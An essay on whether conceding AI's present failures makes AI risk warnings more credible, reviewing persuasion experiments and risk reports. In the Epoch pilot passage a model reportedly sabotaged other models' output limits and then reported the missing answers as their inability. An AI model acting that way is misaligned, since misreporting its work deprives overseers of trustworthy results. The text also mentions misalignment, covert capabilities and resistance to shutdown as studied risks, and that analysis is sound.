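# Do concessions about AI's limitations make risk warnings more credible?

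## What is a concession, and what would it mean for a warning to become more credible?

A concession is a statement in an argument that grants a point against it. A defence lawyer makes one when she tells the jury that her client was at the scene of the crime. Psychologists have run experiments on persuasion since the Second World War, when Carl Hovland and colleagues did so for the US War Department. One of the field's oldest questions is whether a speaker should mention the other side.

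People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) worry mostly about future systems, while their listeners use today's systems and have seen them make mistakes. A speaker who admits those mistakes may seem fair and well informed. She may also give her listeners a reason to stop worrying, since a machine that cannot finish a long project does not sound like one that could escape human control. The same listener can have both reactions, so it helps to specify what the speaker admits and what "credible" means.

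### Four things a speaker can admit

A speaker can admit that current AI systems fail, for example by inventing facts or losing track of a long task. She can also admit that her forecast is uncertain, that earlier warnings from her or her allies were wrong, or that an opposing argument has merit, such as the argument that early regulation might lock in bad rules.

The question of whether a warning should mention AI's limitations is mainly about one admission, that current systems fail. Experiments on other admissions are relevant, but their results don't automatically apply, because each admission gives the listener evidence about something different. For example, people may respect a scientist who gives a margin of error and still worry less after she tells them what AI cannot do. "AI fails at long projects" describes the machines and bears directly on how dangerous they are. "My forecast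 is uncertain" describes the speaker's knowledge, and the danger could still be greater than she fears. "We were wrong before" counts against her record as a forecaster. "My opponents have a point about regulation" may weaken the case for her proposed remedy without weakening the case that AI is dangerous.

Whether an AI failure counts as a concession depends on the warning. A system's tendency to invent facts weakens the claim that AI may soon outwit its makers, but it supports the claim that hospitals should not let AI write prescriptions unchecked. The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce, lists "reliability challenges" and loss of control as separate risks in its chapter on malfunctions.

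### Concessions in real risk assessments

The second edition of that report appeared in February 2026. In its executive summary, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make three of the four admissions. They call AI's abilities "jagged" because leading systems answer expert questions in mathematics and science, yet struggle to count the objects in a picture, reason about physical space, or recover from a simple mistake partway through a long task. They call progress to 2030 uncertain, and think it plausible that it slows or stops, continues at its recent rate, or speeds up dramatically. They also grant critics of early regulation that acting too soon can entrench ineffective measures, but weigh this against the risks of waiting for conclusive evidence. They are summarising the field for governments without recommending any policy, so their admissions show how careful assessors write but don't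 tell us whether such admissions persuade readers.

Sometimes a judgement that risk is low rests mainly on a model's limitations. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the AI developer Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their makers did not intend. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training, and called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also admitted uncertainty by disclosing that their review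 was fairly light and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

A reader can conclude from that verdict that there is no hurry because the risk is low, or that better safeguards should be built now because the risk is low for a reason that will lapse as the models improve. Both readings rest on the same facts, so a speaker who cites the review has to decide whether to say that the models may not stay weak or leave listeners to infer it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI that takes over AI research, the reviewers made more of that reasoning explicit. They agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but added that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

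Anthropic's report also shows that what counts as a concession depends on the conclusion being argued for. The company first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed, and the first limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes. That is a concession in an argument that AI is safe. Someone warning about AI makes the opposite concession, that AI is, for now, less capable than the warning might suggest.

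### One warning in three versions

A single short warning, written three ways, makes the choice concrete. The one-sided version gives only the case for its conclusion:

> AI companies are building systems that plan and act with less and less supervision. A system that plans better than its makers and pursues a goal they never intended could resist their attempts to correct it or switch it off. No one yet knows how to rule this out. Governments should require developers to show that they can keep control of such systems before building them.

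The version with a concession but no reply has one more sentence, just before the call on governments:

> Today's systems still invent facts, and they fail at long projects.

The version with a concession and a reply has that sentence and then another:

> But limits like these have been receding quickly.

Researchers call both of the longer texts two-sided messages. An important difference among such messages is whether they answer the point they concede. Researchers call those that do "refutational" and those that don't "nonrefutational".

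The text with the unanswered concession differs from the one-sided text only in the admission, so comparing those two isolates the effect of the concession. The text with the reply adds both the admission and a new argument for worry. If it does better than the one-sided text, the whole improvement may come from the sentence about progress.

The concession also has to be true when the speaker makes it. A good candidate in late 2026 comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and has been testing models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October round, from designing graphics to planning research. Each model had about the context a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help. The two leaders met 65% of the grading criteria on average.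 Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count that as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, one leader, GPT-6 Astra, capped the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about what those models could do.

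In November Epoch tested six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, though the best average was now 82%. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. So a speaker could truthfully say that the best public models cannot yet do a small research group's ordinary work to the standard its managers expect.

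"They fail at long projects" is a looser claim, and it would be easier to defend if it said how long. After a preliminary evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) thought the model was likely unable to "fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects that span several weeks, though it had solved some hard software tasks that no public model in METR's earlier tests had managed. Even a precise concession can become outdated. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because a model could now do it acceptably, in one try, most of the time.

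### Five things that "more credible" can mean

A warning with a concession could be "more credible" than one without it in any of five senses, and a researcher would ask about each differently.

| Outcome | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Speaker credibility | How much does this person know about AI? How honest is this person being? |
| Message credibility | How accurate and believable is this text? |
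| Risk belief | How likely is it that people will lose control of an AI system, and how bad would it be? |
| Support for policy | Should governments require developers to prove that they can keep control? |
| Resistance to later attack | The same questions again, after the respondent has read a critic's reply |

Speaker credibility gets two questions because it has two parts, expertise and trustworthiness. *Communication and Persuasion* (1953), by Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley, defines expertise as whether the speaker is in a position to know the truth, and trustworthiness as whether she is likely to tell it. A concession can raise one and lower the other. A forecaster who volunteers that her last two predictions failed may seem more trustworthy but less expert.

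For AI warnings, the most important distinction is between speaker credibility and risk belief. A man who reads the version with the unanswered concession might conclude that the speaker is honest and clearly knows these systems, but that he needn't worry yet because she says they can't finish a long project. He now trusts her more but believes less in the danger. This is not unreasonable, since he believed her concession because he trusted her. An experimenter would record a success if the only questions were about the speaker, and a failure if they were only about the danger.

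Message credibility can differ from both trust in the author and alarm about the risk. Readers can judge an unsigned leaflet without any view of its author, and they can believe every sentence of a text yet be less alarmed than a cruder one would have made them. Support for policy depends on beliefs that have little to do with the risk itself. Someone may expect disaster and think regulation useless, or may be unworried about runaway machines and still want strict rules to protect jobs or privacy.

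Resistance to later attack can be measured only after readers see a second message. Right after reading, the one-sided version might score best on every question in the table. But when a critic then points to an AI system's latest blunder, readers of that version may feel that the speaker hid such failures from them. Readers of the version with the reply have already seen the objection and an answer to it. Psychologists call this inoculation: people see a weakened counterargument with its answer so that they resist the full argument later.

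### How to read the numbers

A researcher can compare the versions with a survey experiment. She randomly assigns each respondent to read one version, asks everyone the same questions and compares the answers. Random assignment means the groups start out alike on average, so a difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the versions.

She would report the result as an effect size, d, as in this invented example. Suppose 1,000 people read the one-sided version, another 1,000 read the version with the concession and the reply, and all of them rate the speaker's honesty from 0 to 100. The one-sided speaker averages 60 and the conceding speaker 64. Ratings in each group have a standard deviation of 20, so roughly two thirds of people fall within 20 points of their group's average. The effect size is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation, here 4/20, or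 0.2, which is small. If someone drew one reader at random from each group, the reader of the concession would give the higher rating about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the concession made no difference.

Many papers report the same gap as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. For two groups of equal size, r = d/√(d² + 4). When d is small, r is about half of d, so a d of 0.2 in one paper and an r of 0.10 in another describe gaps of about the same size.

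Another 2,000 people would not give exactly the same 4-point gap. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty, and here it is 2.2 to 5.8 points. If the researcher repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals she calculated this way would contain the true gap. With only 100 readers for each version, the interval would be −1.5 to 9.5 points. Because that range includes zero, the researcher could not tell whether the concession had helped or hurt the speaker.

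A 95% prediction interval is the range in which to expect the result of the next similar study. Suppose a meta-analysis pools many experiments on concessions and finds an average effect of r = 0.10, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.15. There is then little doubt that concessions help on average. But the studies cover different topics, speakers and audiences, and if the true effect varies a great deal among them, the prediction interval might run from −0.20 to 0.40. In that case there would be about a one-in-four chance that the concession backfires in the next setting. A speaker with one speech to give to one audience should therefore care more about the prediction interval than about the average.

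## Do messages that admit the other side persuade better?

On average, two-sided messages persuade slightly better than one-sided ones if the speaker answers the point she concedes, and slightly worse if she leaves it unanswered. Both differences are so small that a particular message may well have the opposite effect. Most of the experiments concern products or facts about the present, but the best-known early one used a forecast that its audience did not want to hear.

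### Soldiers and the war with Japan

In early 1945 the US Army heard that its soldiers' hopes of a quick victory over Japan were harming morale, and it ordered its staff to stress how much fighting remained. The producers of Army orientation programmes often debated whether to mention the other side. Some thought opposing arguments would only raise doubts, while others thought men who disagreed would be rehearsing those arguments anyway and would resent their omission. Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield tested both approaches and published the results in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949). Schramm (1960) reprinted the relevant part in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*.

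They prepared two versions of a radio commentary. In both, the commentator concluded that the war would last at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided version spent 15 minutes on the distances in the Pacific, Japan's stockpiles, the large army it had not yet committed and its people's determination. The two-sided version added four minutes on American naval victories, Japanese shipping losses and other reasons to expect a shorter war. The commentator raised each of these points where it was relevant and argued, in effect, that the job would still be hard.

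The researchers surveyed eight training companies in the first week of April, telling the men it was a general War Department poll. A week later, one randomly chosen platoon from each company heard the one-sided programme, another heard the two-sided programme and a third heard neither. All three groups then answered the question about the length of the war again. The researchers could match the first and second answers of 625 men.

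They counted a man as changing his mind if his estimate moved by at least half a year. The table gives the share who raised their estimate minus the share who lowered it, after subtracting the same difference for the men who heard no programme.

| Group of soldiers | One-sided programme | Two-sided programme |
|---|---|---|
| Had expected less than two more years of war | 36% | 48% |
| Had expected two years or more | 52% | 23% |
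| Had not finished high school | 46% | 31% |
| Had finished high school | 35% | 49% |

The two-sided programme did better with men who initially disagreed, but much worse with men who already agreed. About three in four men initially disagreed, so the two programmes were almost equally effective overall, at roughly 40% and 42%. If the percentages are taken at face value, the two-sided programme works better overall only when more than about 70% of the audience starts out opposed.

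These results are shaky, however. The most striking one in the table is based on only about 50 men in each programme's audience, those who had expected a long war. When the researchers split the men by both schooling and opinion, the one-sided programme was more effective in just one group, the men without a high school diploma who already expected a long war. They calculated that chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 times, but they did not allow for having looked at several small groups.

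Japan surrendered that August, just over three months after V-E Day, so the more persuasive programme had misled its listeners more. Persuasion experiments measure whether people move towards the speaker's view, not whether that view is true.

### Whether the speaker answers the point

Researchers ran dozens more experiments over the following decades, with conflicting results. Mike Allen pooled 26 of them, with 7,547 participants, in *Meta-analysis Comparing the Persuasiveness of One-Sided and Two-Sided Messages* (1991). Two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones, but only by r = 0.041. In 19 studies with 5,624 people, two-sided messages that answered the opposing arguments were more persuasive by r = 0.076. In six studies with 1,819 people, those that mentioned the opposing arguments without answering them were less persuasive than one-sided messages by r = 0.060.

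When Daniel O'Keefe analysed a much larger collection than these six studies in *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999), he found the same pattern. He restated his main averages in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). Concessions with a reply had an advantage of r = 0.08 over one-sided messages across 42 studies, and concessions without a reply had a disadvantage of r = 0.05 across 65. This means a random reader of a concession with a reply would be more persuaded than a random reader of the one-sided text about 55 times in 100, compared with about 47 times in 100 for a concession without a reply. O'Keefe thought the disadvantage natural, because a speaker who raises an objection without answering it has in effect given people a reason to disagree with her.

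Comparing averages from separate studies could mislead if the researchers who included replies to the concessions also happened to choose easier topics. Allen and colleagues guarded against this in *Testing a model of message sidedness* (1990) by comparing all three versions directly, using 17 messages. Again, the concession with a reply persuaded best, followed by the one-sided message and then the unanswered concession.

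O'Keefe's 1999 analysis also separated the speaker's credibility from the message's power to persuade, and advertisements from everything else. His results, always in comparison with a one-sided message, were these:

| Type of message | Speaker credibility | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Concession with a reply, outside advertising | Higher | Higher |
| Concession without a reply, outside advertising | No reliable difference | Lower |
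| Concession without a reply, in advertising | Higher | No reliable difference |

The common belief that admitting a flaw wins trust fits advertising, where people expect sellers to hide flaws. Martin Eisend's meta-analysis *Two-Sided Advertising* (2006) found that two-sided advertisements raised the credibility of the source, seemed more novel, provoked fewer negative thoughts, and improved both attitudes to the brand and intentions to buy. However, it included several effects from the same participants, which makes the body of evidence look larger than it is. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) therefore left it out of their review, *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*.

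Advertisers can also admit to something that hardly matters, which people who warn about AI mostly can't do. A restaurant can say it has no car park without making anyone doubt the food. But a speaker who says that AI systems fail at long projects concedes a limit to the ability she is warning about.

The second row of O'Keefe's table is therefore the most relevant to an unanswered concession in an AI warning. In the experiments outside advertising, leaving a concession unanswered made speakers less persuasive without reliably making them more credible. This is less encouraging than the case of the man who worries less but trusts the speaker more.

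### Why the overall average is zero

O'Keefe and Hans Hoeken returned to these experiments in a review of 1,149 studies on 30 choices that writers of persuasive messages face, such as whether to tell a story or use humour. The 107 comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages, with 20,111 participants, had an average effect of r = −0.002, the closest to zero of all 30.

The 107 comparisons combine the two kinds of concession. Giving each study equal weight, O'Keefe's earlier averages almost cancel out:

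(42 × 0.08 + 65 × (−0.05)) / 107 ≈ 0.001

The average of zero depends heavily on how many researchers happened to test messages with a reply and how many tested messages without one. If those numbers had been reversed, two-sided messages would have looked mildly helpful overall, so the average doesn't mean that concessions make no difference.

O'Keefe and Hoeken's prediction interval is more informative. It runs from −0.277 to 0.273, which means the next similar experiment could plausibly find a sizeable effect in either direction. At the top of that range, a randomly chosen reader of the two-sided text would be more persuaded than a reader of the one-sided text about 66 times in 100, and at the bottom about 34 times in 100.

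Knowing whether the speaker replies to the conceded point narrows the range of likely effects only a little. The gap between O'Keefe's two averages is 0.13, which accounts for about a fifth of the variance among true effects that the interval implies. If the remaining variation is the same for both kinds of concession, a rough calculation gives a prediction interval of about −0.17 to 0.33 for concessions with a reply. About one in four of these would then persuade less than a one-sided message, and about one in three concessions without a reply would persuade more. O'Keefe and Hoeken found a similar pattern across the other choices they reviewed. When they accounted for one further condition, such as the kind of audience or the content of the message, 90 of 93 prediction intervals still included both positive and negative effects.

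The studies have therefore not yet identified the conditions under which a writer can expect each result. O'Keefe and Hoeken advise choosing the form that does better on average, without counting on it or expecting a large gain.

Some of the disagreement among individual experiments is noise. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of r = 0.08 requires about 1,200 participants, and the 107 comparisons averaged fewer than 200 each. A single small experiment in which a concession greatly helped, or backfired, is therefore weak evidence. But the prediction interval already allows for this noise, so its width reflects real differences among messages, topics and audiences. Allen and colleagues did report consistent effects across their 17 messages, but these came from a single research project, and the 107 comparisons cover a much wider range.

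### Newer experiments with people who disagree

If Hovland and his colleagues were right, a concession helps most with listeners who reject the conclusion. Mengran Xu and Richard Petty have studied people whose opposition is especially firm. In a series of studies that began with *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for Morally Based Attitudes* (2021), they gave Americans arguments against views that many of them held on moral grounds.

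*When people hold morally-based attitudes*, an account by Young (2021) for the British Psychological Society, describes two opening studies with 375 participants. People who opposed letting Nazis speak in American high schools read strong arguments for allowing it. Some read a two-sided version, which also acknowledged that people might find this "too much" for high school students. Supporters of gun control read similar texts against their own position. Everyone then rated how open they were to reconsidering. People who read one-sided texts were less open the more their attitude rested on morality, but this link disappeared among those who read two-sided texts.

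However, the speaker had to concede a worthwhile point. In a follow-up, texts that conceded only a weak one, such as that guns are bad because they make upsetting loud noises, did no better than one-sided texts. Admitting that chatbots sometimes write clumsy poems would presumably do just as little to persuade an AI critic.

In three further studies with 963 people, Xu and Petty (*Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes*, 2022) found the same pattern for attitudes that were strong for other reasons, such as certainty or political identity. The relative benefit of the two-sided text grew with the strength of the attitude. Readers seemed to appreciate that the speaker had acknowledged their view, which differs from rating the speaker more highly.

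Being more open to a view falls well short of agreeing with it. In *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages*, Liekefett and Becker (2026) point out that the advantage Xu and Petty found for two-sided messages was in openness, not attitude change. They add that some of the openness questions measured little more than whether the reader liked the message. One of the 2021 studies did find an effect on intentions. People who doubted that everyone should always wear a mask outdoors during the Covid-19 pandemic reported stronger intentions to wear one after a two-sided message than after a one-sided message. But people can intend to wear a mask more often and still oppose such a rule.

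Luisa Liekefett and Julia Becker measured belief itself, in three experiments with 1,124 people in Germany who thought homeopathy works better than a placebo. In the two-sided texts, participants read that some individual studies support homeopathy but that the evidence as a whole shows it is no better than a placebo. The third experiment, with 516 people, compared four two-sided texts with a one-sided text that described only the scientific consensus. More people gave up their belief after the one-sided text than after any of the others. The difference was statistically significant for three of the four two-sided texts, but for the fourth it could be due to chance.

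Liekefett and Becker suggest two reasons. The favourable studies were what these readers wanted to hear, and earlier research had found that even slight disagreement among scientists can make people doubt a consensus. The texts also answered the favourable studies only by citing the wider evidence, without explaining why a few studies can be misleading when the overall result is clear. A more explicit answer might have worked better.

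In an experiment from August 2026, a two-sided message persuaded people better than a one-sided one. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, showed 543 people in China a false claim that pregnant women should avoid the flu vaccine, followed by a correction. The one-sided correction gave only evidence that the vaccine is safe. The two-sided correction acknowledged common worries and then rebutted them. Afterwards, people rated the statement that pregnant women can safely have the vaccine from 1 (totally wrong) to 7 (totally right). The average was 5.34 after the one-sided correction and 5.65 after the two-sided one, a difference of about d = 0.25. The researchers did not ask what people believed beforehand, so they could compare the two corrections but could not tell how far either changed people's minds.

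The vaccine and homeopathy experiments differ in how fully the message could refute the other side. In the vaccine experiment, everyone had already read the false claim, so the two-sided correction revealed little that could weaken it, and it then rebutted the worries outright. In the homeopathy experiments, the favourable studies really existed, and a writer could at most explain why they should not settle the matter. AI warnings resemble the homeopathy texts. Today's systems do fail at long projects, so a speaker cannot refute that point and can only argue that it is less reassuring than it seems.

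A trivial admission earned no goodwill from Xu and Petty's readers, while a substantial one may have given Liekefett and Becker's readers a reason to keep their old belief. The experiments don't show how substantial a concession should be, but they suggest that it is risky to grant a strong point without explaining why the conclusion still holds.

### Where to put the concession

Findings conflict on which side a message should present first. Liekefett and Becker's first two experiments favoured starting with the point that supports the reader's view. People who read about the studies favourable to homeopathy first were more likely to say afterwards that homeopathy does not work than people who read about the consensus first, by 16 percentage points in one experiment and 15 in the other.

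In both experiments, though, participants rated how trustworthy research on homeopathy was after each text. The third experiment repeated the comparison with and without these ratings. With them, putting the favourable studies first raised disbelief by 18 points. Without them, it lowered disbelief by 3 points, which is well within the range of chance. Liekefett and Becker think that believers who had just called the research trustworthy found it awkward to dismiss it moments later. If so, the advantage came from asking about trustworthiness right after the favourable studies, and order alone did little.

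Xu and Petty (2024) found the opposite, with readers becoming more open when the message acknowledged their side at the end than at the start. Liekefett and Becker offer two explanations for the disagreement. First, the two teams measured different things, and a courteous ending may make readers more open even if it doesn't change their beliefs. Second, in Xu and Petty's message with the early acknowledgement, the writer began by saying they were about to explain why masks matter. Readers therefore knew that an argument against them was coming, which may have weakened the effect of the acknowledgement.

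In other studies, putting the opposing point first worked better. Wang and Huang (2024) found this for messages about in-person classes during the pandemic, and Igou and Bless (2003, 2007) found something similar for positive and negative information about products. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992) proposed a model in which order can matter because a piece of information has more effect when opinion has more room to move in its direction. Suppose a woman puts her worry about AI at 50 out of 100. A concession removes a fifth of whatever worry she has, and the case for danger closes three tenths of the gap between her worry and 100. If she hears the concession first, her worry falls to 40 and then rises to 58, which is higher than the 52 she would reach by hearing the case for danger first.

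That calculation assumes that she updates her opinion after each piece. When people instead form one judgement at the end, Hogarth and Einhorn expected the opening information to usually count for more. Someone reading a four-sentence warning probably judges it as a whole, while someone listening to an hour-long debate may revise her view as she goes. So the studies don't justify a general rule about whether to put concessions at the beginning or the end.

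### The three versions of the AI warning

Average results outside advertising predict that, of the three versions of the short AI warning, the one with a concession and a reply should do best, the one-sided version next and the one with an unanswered concession worst. The predicted gaps are so small that a test with a few hundred readers could easily produce a different order by chance, and the true order may also differ for a particular audience.

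If the version with the reply did prove most persuasive, the cause might be its sentence about progress rather than the admission. Many of the older experiments have the same problem, since an answer to an objection usually brings new evidence with it. A researcher could test this by adding a fourth version, which says that AI systems have been improving quickly but admits no failures. If that version did as well as the one with the concession and reply, the admission would be adding nothing to the news of progress.

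The right choice may also depend on the audience. The 1945 results suggest using the two-sided version for sceptics and the one-sided version for people who are already alarmed. A speaker at a rally usually knows which group she is facing, but a newspaper columnist writes for both. The wartime figures come from too few men to establish what proportion of sceptics would justify a concession, but they are a reason to look at results for the two groups separately, since a single average could hide opposite reactions.

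It is less clear whether the general findings apply to forecasts. In a typical experiment, the concession and the conclusion are about the same thing at the same time. A vaccine's side effect, for example, is a drawback of the vaccine now. In an AI warning, the concession is about today's systems and the conclusion is about later ones, so a listener can accept both without contradiction. The concession might therefore weaken the warning less than usual. It might also weaken it more, because people have used today's systems but not future ones, so a failure they recognise may count for more than a danger they have to imagine.

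The reply therefore has to connect the present to the future, unlike a rebuttal about a vaccine. "Limits like these have been receding quickly" is convincing only if the listener accepts that the trend is real and that it will continue. A speaker can support the claim that the trend is real with evidence, such as the rise in the best score on Epoch AI's tests between October and November 2026. That it will continue is still a prediction, and a listener who doubts it has heard a concession without a convincing reply.

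The 1945 experiment comes closest to this situation. The commentator warned of a long struggle that his listeners hoped to avoid. He had to acknowledge real American victories, but he argued that they would not shorten the war enough. His concessions helped with the men who expected a quick victory and hurt with those who did not. But these men were already at war and knew the enemy was dangerous, so they were only estimating how long the war would last. Many people who hear an AI warning are not yet convinced there is any danger, and an admission of weakness may affect their view of whether the threat exists as well as when it will arrive.

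## Why would an admission make a speaker more believable, and when should it?

An admission makes a speaker more believable if listeners think a fair, well-informed person would make it and a propagandist would not. Whether it makes listeners more worried about AI depends on what the speaker admits, because they learn that fact too. Psychologists have tested several explanations of how admissions affect trust, and a short calculation can show how much an admission should change a careful listener's view.

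### Penalties for leaving something out

Suppose a man goes to a talk on the dangers of AI the day after a chatbot invented a court case for him. If the speaker never mentions such mistakes, he may suspect her of hiding them and wonder what else she has left out. The discounting hypothesis in persuasion research is that listeners trust a speaker less when she leaves out an objection they already know. Some US Army staff reasoned this way in 1945 when they argued that soldiers who disagreed with a programme's message would resent hearing only one side.

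Listeners seem to give a speaker credit for dealing with an objection, and little for just mentioning it. If concessions worked only by showing that the speaker isn't hiding the objection, unanswered ones should help too. But in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, as in O'Keefe's reviews, messages with unanswered concessions persuaded slightly worse than one-sided messages. Those speakers could have gained trust but lost more by publicising the objection, but that doesn't fit O'Keefe's other finding that, outside advertising, only answered concessions reliably raised credibility.

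The vaccine experiment by Xu and colleagues does not settle how an answered concession works, although they measured both how credible people found the source and how convincing they found the arguments. People who read the two-sided correction found its arguments more convincing, and this statistically accounted for their stronger belief that the vaccine is safe. But agreeing that "the arguments in this message were convincing" is close to saying that one believes the conclusion, so this result explains less than it seems to. Differences in source credibility accounted for the effect of labelling the correction as coming from a health authority or a chatbot, but the researchers did not test whether the two-sided text also worked by making the source more credible.

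### Honest speakers who seem biased

A listener can believe a speaker is honest and still distrust her because she seems biased. Someone who has spent ten years worrying about AI, for example, may sincerely see danger in every new model. In *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) distinguished a dishonest source, who misreports what she thinks, from a biased one, whose view is skewed. They found that people make this distinction too, and that perceived bias lowers credibility and persuasion on its own.

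A concession could help with either suspicion, because it is some evidence both that the speaker will disclose unwelcome facts and that she can notice them. *Effects of one- versus two-sided messages on perceived bias* (Wallace, Hinsenkamp and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies showing that whether it also makes her seem less biased depends on whether the audience thinks the topic has two sides. If people think it does, a speaker who acknowledges both seems less biased. If they think only one side is reasonable, as most people do about whether the Earth is flat, acknowledging the other doesn't have that benefit.

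This complicates the advice to use two-sided messages with people who disagree. Some opponents of an AI warning doubt that AI will escape human control but consider it an open question, while others think the idea is science fiction. The studies of perceived bias suggest that a concession will make the speaker seem fairer to the doubters, but perhaps not to people who think there is nothing to discuss. The soldiers in 1945 who expected a quick victory were probably more like the doubters, since nobody thought it absurd that Japan might hold out.

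Speakers may also be able to reach people with firm views by acknowledging their position. Listeners can appreciate this, as the readers studied by Xu and Petty did, even if they still think the speaker is biased. Their appreciation is more like a response to good manners than a judgement about evidence, which may be why it made them more open without clearly changing their minds.

The speaker also has to choose which point to acknowledge. People on either side can accept the fact that today's systems fail at long projects. But "there may be no danger at all" is the opposing side's conclusion, and a listener who already thinks AI is dangerous could reasonably ask why the speaker acknowledged it.

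### Fair and unfair accounts of an opponent

Speakers often acknowledge the other side by describing what their opponents think. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, drawing on the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, recommended restating an opponent's position clearly and fairly before criticising it. Both thought this would make the criticism more persuasive.

Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, tested the idea in three experiments with 200 people each. Participants read six short exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B restated those arguments faithfully, distorted them, or said nothing about them, then gave an argument for the other charity. B's own argument was the same in every version.

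In the first experiment, people rated B's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. The average was 4.72 when B said nothing about A's arguments, 4.76 when B restated them faithfully and 4.37 when B distorted them. Distortion lowered B's rating by about d = 0.3. Faithful restatement made almost no difference, although the experiment could have missed a benefit of up to about a quarter of a point. In the second experiment, people also judged the distorting speaker less reasonable, by about d = 0.5.

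The third experiment measured persuasion and found no significant differences in agreement with B or in the choice of charity. Younis suggests that participants judged B's conduct separately from B's argument, which never changed. Loss of trust might matter later, when a speaker asks people to take her word for something. But distortion can work in the short run. Younis describes an earlier study by Bizer and colleagues (2009) in which distortion made a fictitious candidate more attractive to people who thought the election was in a distant state, though not to people who thought it was in their own.

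These results also bear on the discounting hypothesis. Readers had just seen A's arguments and knew what B was ignoring, yet they did not detectably penalize B for it. Perhaps readers penalize a speaker only when she seems to be hiding something, and B could hardly hide points that A had just made. If so, a debater gains little by listing AI's failures after her opponent has already done so. A newspaper columnist writing alone has more to gain, because a reader who knows of the failures may suspect her of hiding them if she leaves them out.

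However, Younis's faithful speakers only repeated the opposing arguments, without granting or answering them. Younis thinks a fair restatement followed by a rebuttal might do better, as answered concessions have in other research. The participants were also bystanders, whereas Dennett and Rapoport were mainly concerned with persuading the opponent whose view the speaker restates. The safer conclusion is that someone warning about AI risks some trust, and probably gains nothing, if she answers only the critic who thinks AI is harmless because chatbots are stupid and ignores the one who doubts that progress will continue.

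### How far a careful listener should move

A simple model shows how a listener who reasons well should react to an admission. The listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk from AI is high, and that the speaker is equally likely to be calibrated or alarmist. A calibrated speaker warns with probability 0.9 if the risk is high and 0.2 if it is low, while an alarmist always warns.

Suppose also that calibrated speakers include a concession in 80% of their warnings and alarmists in 20% of theirs, whether the risk is high or low. In 1,000 such situations, the risk is high in 200 and low in 800, with equal numbers of calibrated speakers and alarmists in each group. The warnings divide up like this:

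| Speaker and message | Risk is high | Risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, with a concession | 72 | 64 |
| Calibrated, without a concession | 18 | 16 |
| Alarmist, with a concession | 20 | 80 |
| Alarmist, without a concession | 80 | 320 |

The risk is high in 190 of the 670 cases where someone warns. A listener who hears a warning and ignores concessions should therefore raise his estimate that the risk is high from 20% to about 28%. The change is small because so many warnings come from people who would have warned anyway.

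If he hears a concession, he is in one of the 236 cases in the first and third rows. The risk is high in 92 of them, so his estimate should be about 39%. If he notices that there is no concession, he is in one of the other 434 cases. The risk is high in 98 of those, or about 23%, so the warning barely changes his estimate.

His trust in the speaker changes much more than his estimate of the risk. He began with a 50% chance that she was calibrated. A bare warning should lower that to 25%, because alarmists issue most warnings. A concession raises it to 58%, and an omission he notices lowers it to 8%.

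Even if the concession proved that she was calibrated, his estimate would be only 90/170, or about 53%, because calibrated speakers sometimes raise false alarms. The concession also matters less if he already has a firm view of her. It raises his estimate by about 11 percentage points if he is undecided, but by only about 6 if he starts out 90% sure that she is calibrated, and about 3 if he starts out 90% sure that she is an alarmist.

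In this model, concessions don't make listeners more worried on average, because speakers who don't concede lose as much belief in total as speakers who concede gain. If every listener notices whether the speaker concedes, 236 of them end up at 39% and 434 at 23%, which averages to the same 28%.

There is some evidence that people reason roughly like this. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people revise their view of a source's reliability depending on how expected its claim is, and give more weight to claims from sources they think are reliable. But the percentages in the model are invented, and in experiments, concessions that the speaker then answers have helped only slightly. Real listeners may think alarmists concede nearly as often as careful speakers do, or may not think about it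 at all.

### The cost of what the speaker admits

The calculation treats the concession as evidence about the speaker but not about AI. That is right if the listener already knew of the failure, because he already accounted for it in his 20% estimate. If he didn't know of it, the failure should also change his estimate of the risk directly.

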